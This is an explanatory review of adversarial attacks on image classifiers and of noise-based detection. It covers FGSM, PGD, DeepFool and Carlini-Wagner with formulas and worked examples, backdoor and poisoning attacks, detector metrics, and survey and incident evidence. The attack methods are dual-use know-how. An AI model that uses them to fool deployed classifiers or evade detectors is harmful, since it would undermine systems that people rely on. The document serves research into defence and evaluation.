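# Common adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how well noise-based methods detect them

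## Image classifiers, attacks and the uses of noise in detection

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, types of road sign or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose settings are learned from labelled pictures. They are accurate on ordinary images but easy to fool deliberately. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely perceptible changes could make a network misclassify every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

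Researchers have since proposed many ways to detect such images, including several methods based on noise. Some add random noise to an image and check how the classifier's output changes. Others look for noise that does not belong in the image, or add noise and then denoise the image. How well these methods work depends a good deal on the attacker and on how one measures success.

### From pixels to a label

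Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels in total. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The network's input is the list of these scaled values.

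Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe what happens next. The layers of the network turn the 3,072 values into one score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the label is "cat". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits (adding 10 to all three changes nothing), so an attacker who wants the label "dog" has to close the gap of 2 between cat and dog.

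A classifier can give an attacked image the wrong label with high probability. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of a set of attacked handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the example above, if the picture does show a cat, the loss is 0.17. If the network had given "cat" a probability of only 1%, the loss would be 4.6. A procedure called back-propagation calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

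*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) points out that the same procedure can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value. If an entry is 0.5, raising the corresponding colour value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005; if the entry is negative, the loss falls. An attacker can use the gradient to choose which values to brighten and which to darken, and most well-known attacks start from it.

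### What the attacker changes, wants and knows

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained classifier. Xu and colleagues give the example of confusing a car's sign recogniser by putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign. A poisoning attack alters the data on which the classifier trains. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. According to the 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the images given to the classifier in use.

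The type of attack determines whether inspecting incoming images can reveal it. An evasion attack leaves a perturbation in the image, and a backdoor attack leaves a trigger, which may be easy to see. But if poisoning has trained the network to misclassify certain ordinary images, those images contain no trace of the attack.

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* that these attacks need larger perturbations and succeed less often.

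Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the classifier's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Definitions of "grey-box", the category in between, vary. NIST uses the term for any partial knowledge. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training data but not the architecture, and Xu and colleagues use it for one who needs the victim network only to train an attack generator.

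Aldahdooh and colleagues grade an attacker's knowledge of the detector separately from knowledge of the classifier. Their levels range from an attacker who is unaware of the detector, through one who knows its type, to one who knows its full configuration. A fixed attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attack is designed with the detector in mind as well. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the classifier, can still be fixed, so the term "white-box" in a paper on detection doesn't tell the reader how hard the test was. The difference can be large. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which new attacks, built to defeat the detectors, broke all ten that were tested.

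A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that a security claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### How large is a perturbation?

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, δ = x′ − x. The attacker's capabilities in an evasion attack usually come down to a budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the size of δ. Size can mean several things here, and researchers mostly use three norms:

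- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of places that differ at all. Carlini and Wagner count pixels here, so a 32 by 32 image has an L0 of at most 1,024; a count of separate colour values would go up to 3,072.

A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, about 0.0314. It allows all 3,072 values in an image to change at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. If they all change by the full amount, the L2 norm of the change is 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74.

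Changing a single black pixel to white has an L0 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 1, the latter about 32 times the budget. Its L2 size is √3, or about 1.73, nearly the same as that of the faint change spread over the whole picture. A budget therefore means little unless the norm is specified. None of the norms matches human vision very well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

### Random noise and chosen noise

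A budget of 8/255 allows roughly 10 to the power 3,780 altered images, because each value has 17 possible settings (one to eight steps up or down, or no change). Adding random noise produces one of these images by chance, whereas an attacker chooses one for its effect on the classifier. The two changes can look equally faint.

Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than an adversarial attack of the same size. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) compares the two on CIFAR-10, with each value in an image changed by at most 8/255. An ordinary network correctly labelled 94.38% of clean test images and 91.31% of images with random noise, averaged over 100 draws per image. Its accuracy fell to 1.25% against projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient in many small steps.

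Random noise fools classifiers far less often than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much stronger. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. For each image, they found the smallest successful attack they could, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to five times that size. In the median pair of classes, only 2.57% of the vulnerable test images changed label even once. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that random changes tend to cancel out inside the network, while adversarial ones add up.

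Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to find out whether a classifier can be attacked. This limit applies to clean images that somebody might attack later, whereas the images a detector checks may already contain a perturbation. Noise-based detection depends on a separate question, which is whether random noise can disrupt a deliberately chosen perturbation that is already in the image.

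### Three uses of noise

Noise probing makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different random noise to each, and measures how the classifier's output changes. The simplest measure is the share of copies that keep the label the classifier gave the incoming image. A low share suggests an attack if noise changes the wrong label of an attacked image more easily than the right label of a clean one.

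*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports how noise affects the classification of clean and attacked images. Clean images were very stable, but moving attacked images completely out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had put them there. The noise strength therefore has to be chosen carefully, because noise that is too weak leaves attacked images with their wrong labels, and at some strength clean images start to lose their correct ones.

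Noise residual analysis examines the image itself rather than the classifier's reaction to it. A filter smooths the image, and subtracting the smoothed version from the original leaves the residual, which contains camera grain, fine texture, traces of compression and, if the image was attacked, much of the perturbation. The detector compares the residual, or statistics drawn from it, with what is normal for clean images. The detector in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) is closely related and relies on the statistical regularities of natural scenes.

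The remaining approach adds noise that should swamp the perturbation, then uses a denoising program to reconstruct a plausible clean picture for the classifier. This is a form of purification, the general name for processing an input to remove a perturbation before classification. The denoising step matters. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that adding Gaussian noise or blur did little to recover the right labels, whereas an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) could learn to remove the perturbations, even those made for other networks. However, the paper also reports that a new attack on the combined autoencoder and classifier succeeded with an even smaller perturbation.

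Detecting an attack does not repair the prediction. A detector that rejects an image leaves the user without a label, which is acceptable if a person can check the image but less so in a moving car. Residual analysis only detects attacks. Noise probing in its basic form also only detects them, but if the system returns the most common label among the noisy copies, it becomes a repair method called randomised smoothing. Purification is a repair method that can also detect attacks, because a label that changes after cleaning is suspicious. Some systems combine two parts, as *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* does with its detector and a separate denoiser.

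### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each image a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. *RAID* (2020), a paper on one such detector, gives the standard definitions. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked images that the detector flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either, so trying to catch more attacks risks more false alarms.

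The following invented counts show three detectors at work on the same 10,000 images, of which 100 carry an attack and 9,900 are clean.

| Detector | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| B | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 95 of 100 | 9,405 of 9,900 | 95% | 95% | 1% |

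All three detectors have a detection rate of 95%, but Detector C flags 95% of all images, which is no better than flagging them at random. Accuracy is no better as a summary when attacks are rare, because a detector that never flags anything would be right on 99% of these 10,000 images.

To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

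The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can hide how well they perform at the false alarm rates that matter in use. A detector that ranks 90% of attacked images above every clean one, but cannot tell the rest from clean images, has an AUC of 0.95 and catches 90% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Another that ranks 90% of clean images below every attacked one, but cannot tell the remaining clean images from attacked ones, also has an AUC of 0.95, yet it catches only 10% of attacks at the same false alarm rate. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), which examines 14 published detectors, leaves out those reported only with an AUC, largely because a single AUC gives no useful bound on how often the whole system fails under attack, whereas error rates at a stated threshold do.

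## Which attacks are most common: research surveys, practitioners and incident reports

A detector that catches 95% of the images altered by one method may miss most of those altered by another, so it matters which attacks are common. Researchers mostly use faint perturbations calculated from a network's gradients, while practitioners worry more about poisoned training data. In the best-documented real cases, the attackers used crude tricks such as blurring part of a web page or wearing a wig.

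### Attacks in the research literature

The literature is too large for anyone to tally by hand. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy from NIST, put it at more than 11,000 preprints between 2021 and July 2024. Their account of white-box evasion gives prominence to four attacks that follow the gradient or use it to solve an optimisation problem:

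- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps and stays within the budget.
- DeepFool treats the network as roughly linear and looks for a short route to another label.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a perturbation that is both small and effective.

All four date from 2014 to 2017. AutoAttack, a later addition to the standard set, runs a fixed sequence of four attacks, including two versions of PGD. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses it as its standard test.

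Experts chose the attacks on the NIST list, so it doesn't measure how often papers use each one. A well-known attack also isn't necessarily a strong one. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain that each new gradient attack outperforms earlier ones in its own paper, which uses its own settings and its own limit on calls to the target network. They built a common benchmark, *AttackBench*, because such comparisons can unfairly favour one attack.

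Researchers prefer these attacks partly because pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradient methods work on images directly. An attacker who changes a computer program or a sentence also has to keep the program working or the sentence meaningful. White-box attacks also test a classifier against the worst case, which Vassilev and colleagues give as the main reason for studying them. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the access ordinary users have.

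Security research on machine learning attacks also focuses mostly on deep networks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed papers from four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those considered only deep learning.

### Attacks that practitioners fear

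For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security (sometimes the same person) at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They asked each organisation which one of 11 attacks would affect it most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes and model stealing second with 6. Ordinary adversarial examples got 2 votes, and adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs, got none. The published votes add up to 29 rather than 28, but one extra vote cannot explain the gap between poisoning and adversarial examples.

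Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that publicity influenced the votes. Many people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting abuse within a day. They also note that the organisations had no cars or drones, which may explain why the interviewees were interested in physical attacks but none voted for them.

In a larger study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire. They found participants through their own contacts and online communities. To avoid steering the answers, they asked about the most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. Few participants named an attack on machine learning. Ordinary security problems, such as access control, came up 35 times.

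Later in the questionnaire, participants rated the relevance of specific attacks and gave reasons. Those who dismissed evasion mostly argued that an attacker could not reach the data their system classifies (11 replies), that the attack did not fit their use of the system (10), or that nobody would have a motive (7). Six who rated it as relevant said it was not a security problem; one thought it might be a case of overfitting, where a network fits its training data too closely. Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real ones, so the ratings carry some information. However, a few people reported high concern about the invented attack.

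The most recent of these studies, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed only 12 professionals. Some were recruited at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Eight of the 12 had worked with neural networks and answered a question about which kind of attack on those networks was most likely.

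| Study | Who answered | Question | Poisoning | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Which attack would affect you most? | 10, plus 4 for backdoors | 2 |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | What are your most pressing security challenges? | 7 | 3 |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 8 professionals | What best describes an attack on a neural network? | 5 | 2 |

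Poisoning ranks first in every row, but the numbers are small and the questions differ too much for the results to be combined. The results are also weak evidence about image classifiers in particular, since only about 6% of the participants in the 139-person study worked in computer vision. Grosse and colleagues found that participants who already knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them, but fewer than three in ten said they had this knowledge.

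### Attacks seen in the field

In the same questionnaire, 24 of the 139 participants said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Of the other 19, nine gave no usable detail, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security incidents such as hijacked computing power.

Two of the three evasion reports involved images. Both described recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned job applicants gaming a recruitment system. One of the poisoning reports described how employees of a partner company, who feared that automation would replace them, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

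Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system checks for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. The system passes pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. The researchers' slides give about 9,000 such pages for July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues, describing the same case, give 4,600.

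Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data. From the rest, the researchers selected 100 evasive pages and published screenshots of them. The people behind these pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the researchers found no sign of optimisation when they analysed the pages manually. Such changes are easy to see and far larger than most research papers allow. There is no obvious reason why a detector designed to find faint, carefully chosen perturbations would flag a cropped logo.

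Attackers may prefer simple methods because they take less effort. Research papers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries to the classifier, but queries are only part of it. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

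The largest numbers come from face recognition. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when fraudsters were seeking pandemic unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 includes only attempts that ID.me caught, so it does not show how often such attempts succeed.

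MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains more sophisticated evasion cases, including a universal attack on the security firm Cylance's AI malware detector. But Vassilev and colleagues describe the ATLAS evasion cases they discuss as research demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

Their real poisoning cases are Tay, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and altered ransomware samples that someone submitted to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service. None involved an image classifier. All three systems kept learning from new data that outsiders could supply. A classifier trained once on a controlled collection is harder to poison.

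*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. It argues that the most practical attacks on these systems are blind changes, which need neither gradients nor queries. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it is not independent confirmation.

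### What the records miss

An incident reaches a public database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and is willing to disclose it. Adversarial examples are much harder to notice and recognise afterwards than a disguise such as a wig, because the altered image looks normal and the classifier returns an ordinary label. An investigator who does find the mistake may blame poor accuracy, as the participants did with the autonomous vehicles.

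The phishing data have a related gap because they cover only pages that left the detector uncertain. A gradient attack can make a network wrong but very confident, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits, and a page that fooled the detector this way would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful than their title suggests. When they ask at the end whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer that they cannot prove it yet.

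Catalogues of demonstrations have the opposite bias, because researchers have much more reason to publish an ingenious attack than a crude one. Refusals to take part can also skew surveys. Nine people who looked at Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire declined because they felt they lacked knowledge or exposure, or found the topic irrelevant to their work. Their absence would tend to inflate the share of participants reporting incidents. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons, and such refusals could hide incidents.

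The records therefore show only that crude evasion happens and that gradient attacks on deployed image classifiers are either rare or rarely recognised. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. Vassilev and colleagues insist on testing against strong attacks tailored to the defence, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that later attacks broke. These positions are compatible if a paper states which attackers its defence is meant to stop. But attackers now use simple tricks partly because they work, and a system that stopped those tricks would give attackers a reason to try something better.

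### The official classification and the attacks to test

The NIST taxonomy is the closest thing to an official classification, although its use is voluntary. It sorts attacks by when they occur in the learning process and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that predict or classify, the attacker's main goals are to make the system unusable (an availability violation), make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation) or extract private information (a privacy compromise). Supply-chain attacks, such as a supplier delivering a tampered model, are another group.

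NIST gives each class of attack an identifier. Evasion is NISTAML.022 and backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023, both under integrity violations. In June 2025 NIST announced an error on the page that lists the identifiers for predictive systems, so a later edition may change some of them.

The classes are too broad for choosing test attacks. FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD all fall under NISTAML.022, and so do printed glasses frames that fool a face recogniser, yet these leave very different traces in an image. Privacy attacks matter less here because their aim is to extract information, not to get an image misclassified. The evidence on prevalence suggests judging noise-based detection against the following families:

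- Gradient attacks within a fixed budget, chiefly FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. These dominate research, and most published detection rates are hard to compare without them.
- Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which leave a detector less to find.
- Black-box attacks. Some use the classifier's scores, some only its labels, and others transfer a perturbation from a substitute network. NIST lists black-box evasion separately, as NISTAML.025.
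- Universal perturbations, which work on most images, and physical ones such as stickers on road signs.
- Simple manipulations, including cropping, masking, blurring and disguise. They have the best field evidence, and few of them fit a small budget in any norm.
- Backdoors, including the clean-label kind (NISTAML.021), in which the attacker cannot change the labels of the training images.
- Poisoning without a trigger, either to get a few chosen images misclassified (NISTAML.024) or to degrade the whole classifier (NISTAML.013). A detector has to look for this in the training data or the trained network.

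## How evasion attacks work

To change the predicted label with a faint perturbation, an attacker has to find out which changes to the image affect the classifier's output. An attacker with full access to the network can do this by computing the gradient. Without full access, the attacker can use another network's gradient, or try changes on the target and observe its outputs. Other attacks make visible changes, such as pasting a patch into the image or rotating it.

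These methods change the image and the classifier's outputs in different ways. The perturbation may cover the whole image or only a few pixels, and it may be strong or barely larger than rounding error. The outputs depend largely on where the image ends up relative to the decision boundary, which is the set of images where two classes tie for the highest score. Some attacks stop just across the boundary, while others continue until the wrong label has a probability close to 100%.

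### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every colour value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so each pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To aim for a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the sign term, which makes t more likely.

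Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from a linear model. Suppose a unit adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255, matching the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Deep networks are not linear, but many of their parts are nearly linear because that makes the networks easier to train.

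In the original experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images from a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand classes, early tests cited in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) found error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Making the budget 16 times larger hardly helped because FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, which is unreliable further from that image.

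FGSM is especially weak when the attacker wants a particular label. Even when Carlini and Wagner allowed perturbations of any size, it produced a randomly chosen target label for only 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. Taking many small steps instead of one raised these figures to 100% and 99%.

The many-step version is the basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced as a simple extension of FGSM:

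xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. After each step, the clip function moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps every value within the limits of a valid image. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one brightness level per step and took ten steps for a budget of eight levels.

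Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces clipping with a more general operation, the projection Π, which returns the nearest image that the budget allows:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Projecting onto an L∞ budget is the same as clipping. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits, and the attacker usually follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also started each run from a random point within the budget. Apart from that start, BIM and the L∞ form of PGD are essentially the same method, and many papers use the names interchangeably.

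The table below shows how three steps of PGD change a single colour value. The value starts at 0.500, the step size is 0.0125 and the budget is 8/255, or 0.0314, so the value must stay between 0.469 and 0.531. The example leaves out the random start and assumes the gradient is positive each time.

| Step | Value before the step | After adding 0.0125 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
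| 2 | 0.5125 | 0.5250 | 0.5250 |
| 3 | 0.5250 | 0.5375 | 0.5314 |

At step 4, the value stays at 0.531 if the gradient is positive again and drops to 0.519 if it has turned negative. The gradient for any one value can change sign between steps because the other 3,071 values are changing too. FGSM would have moved this value to 0.531 in one step and left it there.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing much better perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The final losses were very similar, even though the perturbations were far apart, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find significantly higher losses. The result also matters for detection, because if one image has a great many equally good perturbations, a detector cannot rely on matching known ones.

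Ordinary networks for ImageNet fail at even smaller budgets than those for CIFAR-10. In *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), PGD with a budget of only 2/255 reduced one network's accuracy from 77.0% to 7.2%. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack.

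FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so its noise has almost uniform strength. PGD changes many values by the maximum allowed amount and others by less. Both attacks spread noise over the whole image, including smooth areas such as sky, where added noise should be easiest to spot. PGD also tends to make the classifier confidently wrong, because it keeps increasing the loss after the predicted label has changed.

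### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

The attacks above increase the classifier's error as much as they can within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats every decision boundary as if it were flat and heads for the nearest one. If the current label is c, the L2 distance to the boundary with another class k is

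distance = |zₖ − z꜀| / ‖wₖ − w꜀‖₂

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is the rate at which that gap closes when the image moves straight towards the boundary. For a deep network, w stands for the gradient of each logit at the current image.

The picture from the first section has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Suppose that moving the image by one unit of L2 distance can close the gap between the cat and dog logits by at most 4, and the gap between cat and frog by at most 10. The boundary with dog is then 2/4 = 0.5 units away, and the boundary with frog is 3/10 = 0.3 units away. DeepFool therefore moves the image toward the frog boundary, even though frog was the least likely label.

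Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool recalculates after each move. It stops as soon as the label changes (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the image often landed exactly on the boundary, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

For one ImageNet network, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because FGSM used a single budget for all images, chosen so that 90% of them were misclassified, and because perturbations were measured in L2 although FGSM works with an L∞ budget. Still, these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 25.

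DeepFool takes the shortest route it can see at each stage and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation overall. Carlini and Wagner found smaller ones by turning the search into a single optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation δ. The second measures how far the perturbed image's logit z for the target label t is below the highest logit among the other labels. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. A value that is too small leaves the perturbation too small to change the label, and one that is too large makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works.

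The parameter κ (kappa) sets how far the target label's score must exceed the others. If the attacker wants "dog" in the example, the margin starts at 4 − 2 = 2 and reaches zero when the score for "dog" equals the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling at that point, so the search settles at the boundary, where "dog" has a probability of at most about 50%. With κ = 5, the second term keeps falling until "dog" is 5 ahead of both other classes, which corresponds to a probability of at least 98.7%. This extra confidence requires a larger perturbation.

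The attack's strength depends largely on the second term. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions and found that the worst needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which most earlier attacks used. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows very quickly further out, so no single value of c works throughout the search.

Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation for a random target label had an L2 size of 0.33, or about one and a half brightness levels per value if spread evenly over the image. That is less than a fifth of what a budget of 8/255 allows. On ImageNet, where each image had 268,203 colour values, the average perturbation needed to get any wrong label was 0.32. If an image stores whole-number brightness levels, a perturbation of that size can change at most about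 6,700 values, by one level each, which leaves very little for a detector that looks for foreign noise to find.

### Confident errors and errors near the boundary

An attack's stopping rule affects detection more than the choice of attack does. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps, but an attacker can stop it at the first wrong label, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack leaves the image near the boundary if κ is zero and well past it if κ is large. A detection rate for PGD or C&W is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the budget, the number of steps and the value of κ.

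A little random noise can easily push an image back across the decision boundary if the image has only just crossed it. Evidence is mixed on whether images misclassified with high confidence resist noise better, because a classifier's confidence in a label is not the same as the label's stability under noise.

Kurakin and colleagues tested stability by printing attacked images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. They then measured how many of the images that had fooled the network were classified correctly after being photographed. Besides FGSM and BIM, they tested a targeted version of BIM, which aims for the label the network considers least likely. The budgets in the table are in brightness levels.

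| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM, least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

At every perturbation limit, the simple one-step attack was the most likely to still work after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks make finer adjustments, which printing and photography easily destroy.

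A repeat of the experiment used images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. At a budget of 16, the share of FGSM images that recovered fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, as one might expect. For BIM it rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, and for the least-likely version from 72.2% to 87.5%. Each figure is based on about a hundred images, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the iterative attacks seem to have raised the network's confidence by fitting the perturbation very closely to the exact pixel values.

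Digital changes had similar effects in a test on 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast undid the attack in fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid it in as many as 80% to 90% of the images from iterative attacks, but none of them undid every attack.

In a more general version of this explanation, Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks find perturbations that overfit to one image, so random noise partly reverses their effect and moves the scores back towards the true class. If they are right, noise probing may catch confident errors as well as marginal ones. However, this would be a side effect of how the usual attacks search, because the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the perturbation to be fragile.

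### AutoAttack

PGD's results depend on its settings, and poor settings can make a weak classifier look strong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame the fixed step size and the usual training loss in particular.

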